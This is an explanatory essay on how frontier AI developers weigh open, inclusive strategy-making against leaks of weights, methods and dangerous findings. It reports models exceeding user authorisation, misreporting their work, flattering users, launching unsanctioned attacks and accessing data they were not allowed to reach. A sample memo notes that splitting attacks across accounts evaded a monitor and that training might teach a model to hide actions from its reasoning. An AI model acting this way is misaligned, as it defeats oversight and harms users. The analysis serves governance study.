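# Open Strategy-Making and Information Security at Frontier AI Developers

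## What is decided, who takes part, and what has to be kept secret

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company's safety and deployment strategy consists of its decisions about what to train, how to test it, what safeguards it needs, and when and to whom to release it. Employees and outsiders often know things that would improve these decisions, and the decisions affect many people outside the company. But taking part usually requires information, some of which could do serious harm if it leaked. A developer therefore has to choose how many people to involve and how much to tell each of them.

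### A release decision on mixed evidence

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Geo News (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that the model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in tests it had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on how it reported its work to the user. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

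Results like these are not enough to decide what to do. A few weeks earlier, on 3 September, OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, despite a different set of mixed results. OpenAI reported that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its "monitorability" had fallen, meaning that its misbehaviour would be harder for a monitor to detect. The company added a monitoring system to the model's external use. Both choices may have been right, but each depended on a judgement about which weaknesses safeguards can cover, and people with different jobs and interests could reasonably disagree about that.

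Withholding GPT-6.1 hurt OpenAI commercially. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The harm was limited, since the safety report on the model's successor, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed about seven weeks later. Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but should not have been the one making it. A company earns more when it has the best model, and its competitors may show less restraint.

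### The decisions and the possible participants

Release comes late in the series of decisions a developer makes about a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, describes most of the series for that model.

| Decision | What the company has to settle | What OpenAI did with Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Whether to start, pause or resume a training run | Paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another organisation's systems; restarted one large run on 28 August |
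| Testing | Which capabilities and behaviours to test, and how | Built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws, because of concern that the model's training had contaminated an older test |
| Classification | Whether the results cross a danger threshold | Rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level |
| Safeguards | Which protections to add, and how much disruption to accept | Added monitoring that can stop a task, knowing that it would sometimes stop legitimate work |
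| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, for what, and under what supervision | Monitored internal use with a system like the one it later applied to customers |
| Release | Who gets access, and when | Gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first |

The thresholds come from the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

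Internal use is the easiest of these decisions to overlook, because it involves no public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It argues that developers will use the most capable systems internally first and may never release some of them. If so, a company could open its release decisions to wide scrutiny and still make its most consequential choices in private. Disclosure has increased a little since then, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment.

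The people who could take part include executives, who normally make the final decision, and the board of directors that oversees them. Safety staff run and interpret the tests. Other employees each know different things, such as how a training run behaved or what customers do with a product. Outside assessors run separate tests and have fewer commercial ties. Those for GPT-6 Astra included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Governments could do more than assess models, and Jackson wants a legal framework under which they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the people at risk are members of the public, who have the least access to the evidence. They now contribute mainly as users, whose reactions companies measure.

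### Open Strategy

Management researchers use the term Open Strategy for strategy-making that reaches beyond top managers. *Opening Strategy* (Whittington, Cailluet and Yakis-Douglas, 2011) traced strategy as a profession from the 1950s onwards and used the term for a long shift towards more transparency and inclusion, inside and outside organisations. *Defining Open Strategy* (Seidl, von Krogh and Whittington, 2019) contrasted it with two older traditions. In Alfred Chandler's work of the 1960s, strategy belongs to top management alone. In Jay Barney's resource-based view of 1991, companies keep their plans secret so that competitors cannot imitate them.

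*Open Strategy* (Hautz, Seidl and Whittington, 2017) defines the term using the same two dimensions. Transparency is how much people can see of a company's strategy and of how the company makes it. Inclusion is how many and what kinds of people can contribute. Open Strategy means more transparency, more inclusion, or both, though Hautz and colleagues allow for a company becoming less open again when openness creates problems.

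Each dimension has parts that can vary independently. A company can share a little information with everyone or all of it with a few people, and Seidl and colleagues count both as partial transparency. Inclusion varies with how many people take part, how deeply they are engaged, and whether they have any right to decide. Top managers usually set the rules on what participants may see and discuss, and the participants cannot change them.

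A company can be transparent without being inclusive. Firms planning a merger often explain their strategy to shareholders and analysts who had no part in making it. *Path to Astra* likewise told readers what OpenAI had decided and why, but gave them no role in the decision. Other firms invite outsiders to contribute while telling them little. Seidl and colleagues describe firms that post technical problems on InnoCentive, a platform where outsiders propose solutions, but withhold information about the technology under development. This protects the firm's position but also produces solutions that do not fit the problem. The example comes from research on innovation, but a developer runs the same risk when it asks specialists to assess a model and tells them little about it.

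Neither dimension by itself gives anyone a vote. Julia Hautz says in *Open Strategy in Practice with Julia Hautz*, an interview on the podcast Strategy Meets Reality, that Open Strategy is "not democracy". When Siemens consulted more than 3,000 participants on its sustainability strategy, they could cast advisory votes on one another's ideas, but a jury of senior managers picked the winners. Dobusch and colleagues, cited by Seidl and colleagues, treat democratic decision-making as essential to anything that claims to be open. Seidl and colleagues themselves use the term more broadly, treating decision rights as sometimes important and sometimes absent. Their usage suits AI developers better, since most proposals for involving staff stop well short of giving them a vote.

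A 2025 episode at OpenAI shows what the difference can mean in practice. Before the company launched an update to its GPT-4o model, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Its other evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The testers had been consulted but had no power to stop the release. However, a vote among everyone who had tried the model would probably have approved the launch too, because users liked the update.

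Voting also spreads information further than consultation does, because someone who votes on a release needs enough evidence to judge the whole question, whereas a company can consult a specialist on just one part of it.

### What a leak could give away

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files that store them has the model without paying to train it. A thief would also escape some of the safeguards. OpenAI describes protections for Astra that include refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that look for dangerous requests, and a team process for detecting and disrupting abuse. If the model ran on someone else's computers, only the refusals would remain, and further training could weaken them.

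Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods that would help a rival or a state build a comparable model. An employee can memorize one and take it to a competitor, and the company can't reverse the leak. Some of these methods concern safety. OpenAI reports that in a set of tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It credits "new training techniques" but doesn't describe them. Publishing the techniques might help other developers make their models safer, but it might also help attackers look for ways around them.

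An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In one test, for example, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI said it was reporting them to V8's maintainers, who need the details to write a fix. An attacker with the same details could exploit the flaws until they are fixed. The danger depends on who learns about the flaws and when, so a blanket rule for or against disclosure would fail.

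### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

One argument for involving more people in strategy is that they can catch mistakes. Top managers tend to share assumptions, and people closer to the work know things that never reach them. Outsiders can help too. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute then found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and the tests differed from OpenAI's, so the findings do not strictly conflict, but OpenAI's results alone gave a more favorable picture. Openness may also make decisions more legitimate, since people can accept a choice they dislike if they could see the reasons or influence the result, although Seidl and colleagues warn that participants may regard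 the exercise as manipulation. Finally, in Strategy Meets Reality, Hautz says that people who help to shape a strategy feel that it is partly theirs and work harder to carry it out. At an AI developer, that could mean that engineers follow a safeguard even when it slows them down.

The first reason to involve few people is theft, since each extra person with access is another whom a thief can bribe, deceive or hack. The second is misuse, because details of how a model finds software flaws, or of what gets past its safeguards, could help an attacker who never obtains the weights. Companies also want to protect their competitive position. Stix and colleagues expect this motive to grow, because a developer that uses its best model to automate its own research could pull further ahead of its rivals, and would then have reason to keep the model to itself. Managers who do not realize what a detail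 is worth to a competitor can give away such an advantage by accident. Commercial secrecy mainly benefits the company, while protection against theft and misuse can benefit everyone, and outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. They may also suspect a company of hiding embarrassing incidents. According to Jackson, OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Insiders can also disagree about what needs protecting, as they did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

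Little research studies Open Strategy in AI companies directly. The roughly two dozen studies that Seidl and colleagues list include work on Siemens, Shell, the US Navy and a small drinks company, so much of the argument about AI developers relies on findings from other organisations. Some should apply fairly well, such as how employees react when managers ask for their views and then ignore them. Others were weak to begin with. For example, Seidl and colleagues say that empirical research on whether openness improves the execution of a strategy is still lacking. The findings apply least well to the harm a leak can do. Their chapter treats exposure mainly as a loss of competitive advantage for the company, but a stolen model or an unpatched software flaw can hurt people who have no connection with the company.

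## Sorting information by the harm a leak would do

Before a developer can decide who sees a piece of information, it has to work out what harm a leak would do. Confidentiality agreements are little help with this. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, its staff sign an agreement covering "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information", including anything non-public that a competitor could use against the company. The same rule covers the model's weights and next month's launch date, so a manager who wants to ask staff about the launch can't tell from the agreement what to leave out.

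### Danger to the public and loss to the company

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) drew finer distinctions in *Information Hazards*, sorting the harms that true information can do by the form in which the information is transmitted and by its effect.

Three of the forms matter most to an AI developer. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or working code that exploits an unpatched software flaw. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can act on without the details, such as the knowledge that one style of request gets past a model's safeguards. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, which can show attackers which of their many options are promising. A public remark that the model is unusually good at one kind of attack could create this hazard. Removing the details from a document deals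 with the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard.

Bostrom distinguishes information hazards by their effect. In an enemy hazard, information strengthens someone who may attack us, while in a competitiveness hazard it strengthens a rival who means no harm. He treats loss of intellectual property as a special case of competitiveness hazard and lists embarrassment separately. A model obtained by criminals would be an enemy hazard to the public, and a leaked launch date would be a competitiveness hazard to the company. Embarrassing information can be good for the public, for example when it shows that managers ignored a warning.

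The categories overlap, since a stolen training method could help a rival firm and, through it, a foreign army. Bostrom also defined hazards from the point of view of whoever stands to lose, so a criminal faces a hazard when the police might learn where he is. A company that uses the typology therefore has to decide whose losses to count. Even then it won't know how strictly to guard anything, because Bostrom listed kinds of harm without estimating how common or serious they are, or weighing them against the benefits of disclosure.

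### Seven kinds of information

The kinds of information that come up in safety and deployment decisions differ in who wants them, what harm a leak would do, whether the company could repair it, and how quickly the information becomes outdated. The assessments below are rough.

| Information | Who would want it | Harm from a leak | Can the company undo it? | How long it stays sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
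| Model weights | States, criminals, rivals | The thief can run the model and strip out its safeguards | No | Until equally capable models are freely available |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals and states with enough chips and engineers | The thief saves research time and money | No | Weeks to years |
| Security details | Anyone planning a theft | Every other theft becomes easier | Mostly, by changing passwords or systems | Until the company changes them |
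| Dangerous-capability findings | Attackers, but also defenders | Severe for a working attack, slight for a test score | For software flaws, once users install a fix; for biological methods, no | Until the fix, or indefinitely |
| Product plans | Rivals, investors, journalists | Commercial loss | Partly, by changing the plan | Until the launch |
| Safety findings | Regulators, researchers, other developers, some attackers | Mostly embarrassment; danger if they show a way round a safeguard | Partly, by repairing the safeguard | While the model is in use |
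| Records of strategic debate | Journalists, litigants, rivals | Embarrassment, and more guarded discussion afterwards | No | Plans date in weeks; evidence of who knew what lasts for years |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The method is worth much less to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it, although they could still sell it. Methods are also harder to guard, because a company can keep weights on a few protected servers, while methods exist in code, documents and people's memories. Some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

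These secrets lose value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a secret method that halves the computing power needed for training gives a developer a lead of roughly eight months, or less if a rival finds it independently.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how much a well-connected safety researcher would gain from the private information inside a frontier developer. They guess that it would be about as useful as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months, which is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. The lead has sometimes been longer. For example, OpenAI finished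 the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Of the inside information that bears on safety, Buck and Anders consider unpublished algorithms the least important and knowledge of how companies train current models to behave well the most important. If they are right, people weighing a safety decision can often do without the algorithmic secrets that a thief would most want.

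In two rows of the table, some material is much more dangerous than the rest. Dangerous-capability findings range from a test score to a working attack, and safety findings range from an awkward failure rate to the exact wording that defeats a safeguard. It is therefore better for a company to classify each part of a document separately. Otherwise one dangerous paragraph keeps ten harmless pages restricted, and managers who find those pages embarrassing have an excuse not to release them.

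### RAND's five security levels

Once a company has decided what to protect, it has to decide which attackers to protect it from. The usual vocabulary for this comes from a 2024 RAND report. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) defines five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop, and describes each attacker by the size of a typical operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
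| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
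| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts developers' security at broadly level 3, which isn't meant to stop a state. It credits Anthropic with some steps towards level 4, including a rule that only approved programs can run on certain machines and a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The data limit helps protect weights because they make a very large file, but it doesn't prevent the leak of a training trick that fits in one sentence.

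The estimate is a judgement rather than an audit, and practice may be uneven. The level 2 benchmark already requires a company to keep weights on servers and off laptops, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at some developers still had weights on their own machines. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

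Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic secrets, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They take no position on which secrets deserve protection. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its training methods. Levels 1 and 2 cost little. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work, with travel restrictions, screening at the exits and, at level 5, possibly on-site housing.

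### How secrets have got out

The best-documented theft by an insider was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice described the trial evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account. They described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

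A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft convictions. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

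It is unclear how much harm the theft did. Ding's lawyer said at the trial that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge described the theft in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the judge is right, it did not take much skill to get 2,000 pages out of Google.

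The case against former xAI engineer Xuechen Li rests so far on the company's allegations. Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to all of xAI's technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, and that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that in September 2025 his lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order.

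xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In her first ruling, which MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes, the judge said that xAI might have claims against a couple of former employees but had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. She dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. An employee can apparently take a great deal without the new employer ever receiving it.

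Other losses did not involve theft by staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system prematurely revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. The essay relays other people's reports, so the evidence is weaker than in the court cases.

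These three exposures belong in different rows of the table. Early news of a model mainly reduces the company's control over its launch. Leaked source code can't be recalled, though what it reveals depends on its contents. Access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was the most dangerous to other people but also the easiest to end. The essay does not report that the group copied the weights, and without them its access would last only until Anthropic cut it off. The March error also fits the expectations of RAND's experts, who rated misconfiguration as an opening that even amateurs could exploit.

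None of these accounts describes someone leaking information that a company had shared to get their views on strategy. Ding was an engineer who took technical documents. The contractor needed access to a model, and the March exposures were publishing mistakes. Li's case is the least clear, because one of the first 20 engineers at a company probably hears a lot about its plans, but xAI says it gave him access so that he could build and train its models.

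That is weak evidence that consultation is safe. Companies sue more readily over copied files than over secrets passed on in conversation, and plans do leak, as OpenAI's plans for its Astra model did in September 2026. Consultation also leaves a written record that outsiders can steal. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. Still, the people who build the models already know the secrets that would do the most lasting damage if leaked, whether or not anyone consults them.

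### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information that their own task requires. The milder forms are standard advice. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving each user minimum access, labelling sensitive information, and requiring a second administrator's cooperation for security-critical tasks. Press reports in 2025 described OpenAI restricting staff access to sensitive projects. However, compartmentalisation at AI companies seems to be partial. Buck and Anders say that the companies have "some compartmentalization", but guess that a technical employee still knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

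Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the options with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs. At level 3, the summary passes through a channel that logs each transfer, and the teams have codenames, such as ALPINE, that reveal nothing about their work. Plain codenames also help because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth pursuing.

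At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, so she sends her request through an administrator. This would stop a spy in her position, but it would also stop her from mentioning over lunch that the data she is about to supply could spoil a safety test. The experts at RAND's workshop broadly agreed that strict measures protect secrets and slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the delay.

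AI coding assistants are a newer way for compartments to fail. If a company gives an assistant access to most of its code, the assistant can reveal one team's work to a member of another team who asks an innocent question. Security staff at frontier developers told RAND's researchers that they increasingly worry about this. Rules about who may open a file also have to cover software that reads files for people.

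### Redacting a release memo

Dr. Chen's summary works because her question is narrow. A decision about release is broader, and a made-up memo shows how much of the reasoning survives when a company removes the technical secrets:

> We recommend releasing the model to all customers on 12 May, without its advanced cybersecurity functions. In tests it wrote working attacks on 3 of 40 unpatched flaws, one of them in the image decoder of a popular browser. The previous model wrote none. Our monitor stopped 94% of test attacks. Most of the attacks it missed were split across several accounts. The new training method (details attached) cut unauthorised actions from 6% of tasks to 2%. A rival will probably launch in mid-June. The head of testing wants two more weeks to fix the monitor, but the head of product thinks the fix can follow the launch.

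The location of the browser flaw has to go, along with the trick that defeats the monitor and the details of the training method:

> We recommend releasing the model to all customers on 12 May, without its advanced cybersecurity functions. In tests, it wrote working attacks on 3 of 40 unpatched flaws, while the previous model wrote none. Our monitor stopped 94% of test attacks, and most of the misses share one cause, which we could fix in two weeks. A new training method cut unauthorised actions from 6% of tasks to 2%. A rival will probably launch in mid-June. The head of testing wants to wait for the monitor fix, but the head of product thinks the fix can follow the launch.

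Staff who read this version can still debate most of the decision. They can ask whether 94% is good enough when customers won't get the cybersecurity functions. They can also notice that a two-week delay would move the launch to 26 May, still ahead of the rival, which makes the head of product's position harder to defend.

Readers could not notice this if the company also removed its product plans. Without the two dates, they can't tell what a delay would cost. If the company then replaces "94%" with "most", they can't distinguish a small gap from a large one, and if it deletes the disagreement between the two managers, they can't see that there is anything to decide. These later cuts protect the company's commercial position and reputation but do little for public safety, and they remove most of what a person would need to give useful advice.

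So a company can discuss when and how widely to release a model without giving away its technical secrets. It is harder to discuss whether the evidence is sound. A security engineer who read the full memo might insist on the delay because splitting an attack across several accounts is an obvious tactic. Readers of the redacted memo can't tell whether the weakness is obvious or obscure. The company could restore the case for delay by adding that a competent attacker would probably find the weakness within days, but readers would have to trust whoever made that estimate. The added sentence would also be an attention hazard if it reached the public before the fix, so even the redacted memo should stay inside the company until then.

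The training method is more awkward to withhold, because readers need to know part of it to interpret the fall from 6% to 2%. The model might be taking fewer unauthorised actions. But if the method penalised the model for mentioning such actions in its written reasoning, the model might have learned to hide them, and a test that relies on that reasoning would miss some. Buck and Anders want to know more about how companies train reasoning models partly because it would show how much pressure the training puts on that reasoning. The memo could state in one sentence whether the method penalised such mentions, without revealing the training recipe. If the memo omits that sentence, most readers won't know that anything is missing and will trust the 2% figure.

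## Deciding how many people to let in

Even a carefully redacted memo carries some risk. Each extra reader adds to that risk but might also notice a mistake. A small model can show how a company might weigh the added risk against the chance of catching a mistake. The model uses illustrative round numbers, not measurements from any AI developer.

### A model of leaks and catches

Suppose that a company shows a plan to a circle of n people, and that each of them leaks it with probability p in a year. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose also that the plan contains a serious flaw, which each person independently spots with probability q. The chance that someone catches it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With p = 0.1% and q = 5%, the results are:

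| People in the circle | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone catches the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The first 50 people provide nearly all the benefit. Adding another 50 raises the catch rate by only seven percentage points but almost doubles the leak risk.

Let B be the value of catching the flaw and C the cost of a leak. The nth person improves the catch rate only if they spot the flaw and the other n − 1 people all miss it, which has probability q(1 − q)^(n−1). In the same way, they make a leak more likely only in the case where they leak and nobody else does. So the company should admit the nth person as long as

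B·q·(1 − q)^(n−1) > C·p·(1 − p)^(n−1)

Because q is larger than p, the left side shrinks faster as the circle grows, and at some point it drops below the right side. Taking logarithms gives the cut-off:

n − 1 < ln(Bq/Cp) / ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a leak costs as much as a catch is worth (C = B), the right side is 77.8, so the best circle has 78 people. If a leak costs ten times as much, the best circle has 33. If it costs a hundred times as much, the company should admit nobody beyond the people who need the information to do their jobs, because even the first extra person brings an expected benefit of 0.05B and an expected cost of 0.1B.

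The circle doesn't have to be exactly the optimal size. When the harm from a leak, C, equals B, a circle of 50 people gives 96% of the net value of the optimal 78. The ratio of C to B matters much more than the exact size, and redaction can change it. If removing the location of an unpatched software flaw from a memo cuts C from 100B to 10B, the optimal circle grows from nobody to 33 people.

The model also mixes two timescales, since people review a plan once but can leak it for as long as they remember it. If the plan stays sensitive for five years instead of one, the best circle size at C = B falls from 78 people to 50.

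### Blind spots

Assuming that reviewers spot flaws independently is optimistic, because people with the same training who work on the same product tend to miss the same things. Suppose that nobody in the group can see half of all flaws. The best circle size then falls from 78 to 65 when C = B, and from 33 to 19 when C = 10B. The group of 65 would catch only 48% of flaws, and no number of similar people could catch more than 50%.

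Suppose the company can find a different kind of reviewer, who has a 5% chance of spotting each of the flaws that the group can't see. Adding one such person to the 65 raises the catch rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points for a 66th person of the original kind. A mixed group of 26, with 13 of each kind, would catch about as many flaws as the 65 similar people, and its leak risk would be 2.6% instead of 6.3%.

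A company that wants a second opinion on a release should consider which perspectives its reviewers lack before deciding how many people to add. If ten machine-learning researchers have already read the memo, a security engineer or someone who handles customer complaints is probably more useful than an eleventh researcher.

### How often people leak

The illustrative leak rate of 0.1% could be badly wrong. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is a widely reported attempt to estimate the real rate, intended to show that a secret such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. Grimes modelled leaks as rare, independent events. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the model sets the expected number of leaks a year, φ, at 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−tφ). Grimes took three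 secrets that did come out, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by that time, and solved for p.

| Secret | People he assumed knew | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
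| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI's rate, which is 60 times higher, the limit would be about 20 people.

The journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the headcounts guesswork. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes had deliberately used large headcounts to get a lower bound on the leak rate. But Robbins also pointed out that the sample contains no secrets that people kept, and including those would lower the rate. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other choices outweighed it. Hagen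 (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, concluded that Grimes's argument does not succeed and that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail. Because some of the errors raise the estimate and others lower it, three cases can't settle whether the true rate is higher or lower than Grimes's figures.

The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. For secrets whose keepers die off over time, Grimes drew curves on which the total chance of exposure rises and then falls, which is impossible because a secret can't become secret again. A reader explained the error on the journal's website three days after publication (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes fixed the equations in a *Correction* (2016) and noted that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. Robbins was more troubled that the journal's expert reviewers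 had missed something that he and others saw almost immediately. This is a small example of how a wider readership can catch an error that a few chosen reviewers all miss.

All three cases involve wrongdoing inside US government bodies, so their leak rates may be a poor guide to the rate for launch plans at a technology company. When C = B, the model's best circle size is 184 people at Grimes's lowest rate, 105 at his highest and 78 at the illustrative rate. When C = 100B, the sizes are 94, 14 and zero. A company can therefore choose a circle size for low-stakes information without knowing its leak rate precisely. For the most dangerous information, the best size depends heavily on the leak rate, and Grimes's estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 60.

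### Who leaks, and who pays attention

Differences in people's leak rates matter only if the company can tell who is more likely to leak. A group picked at random poses the same risk whether each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, or one person in a hundred has a 10% chance and the others have none. If the company has some idea who is careless, it can do better by judging each candidate separately, comparing the chance that they would notice something everyone else misses with the added chance of a leak.

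For people who already know the secret, that extra chance may be close to zero, or could even be negative, because exclusion can provoke leaks. Frederic Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI kept him out of the decision and ignored the several hundred letters he wrote them in the years before he exposed the bureau's forensic tests in 1998. Grimes also suggests that rapidly removing people from a conspiracy would cause panic and disunity among the rest and make them more likely to talk.

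Suppose that 100 engineers know about a weakness in a model's safeguards, and that being ignored doubles each engineer's chance of leaking it within a year from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one leak that year rises from 9.5% to 18%. That increase is larger than the 7.5% risk from telling 78 new people. Nobody knows whether being ignored really doubles the rate, but a company that counts only new readers when deciding how many people to let in leaves this risk out.

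Reviewers may also put in less effort when they can rely on one another, so adding people can raise the risk of a leak without catching more flaws. Suppose that ten reviewers each have a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, but that in a group of 100 each person puts in a tenth of the effort and has a 0.5% chance. Going from ten reviewers to 100 would then lower the chance that someone spots the flaw from 40% to 39%, while raising the risk of a leak from 1% to 9.5%.

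Something like this may have happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's Bin Ladin unit received a cable in March 2000 reporting that a suspected terrorist had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but none acted. The officer who had handled the case was no longer responsible for it, and the others may each have assumed that it was someone else's job. A developer can reduce the problem by asking each reviewer a specific question and expecting a written answer.

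Spotting a flaw also helps only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI take a later warning more seriously.

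### The unilateralist's curse

Some disclosures come from people who mean well and have thought carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one of N people misjudges it and acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance of doing so. This is the same formula as for leaks, although nobody in this group is careless or disloyal.

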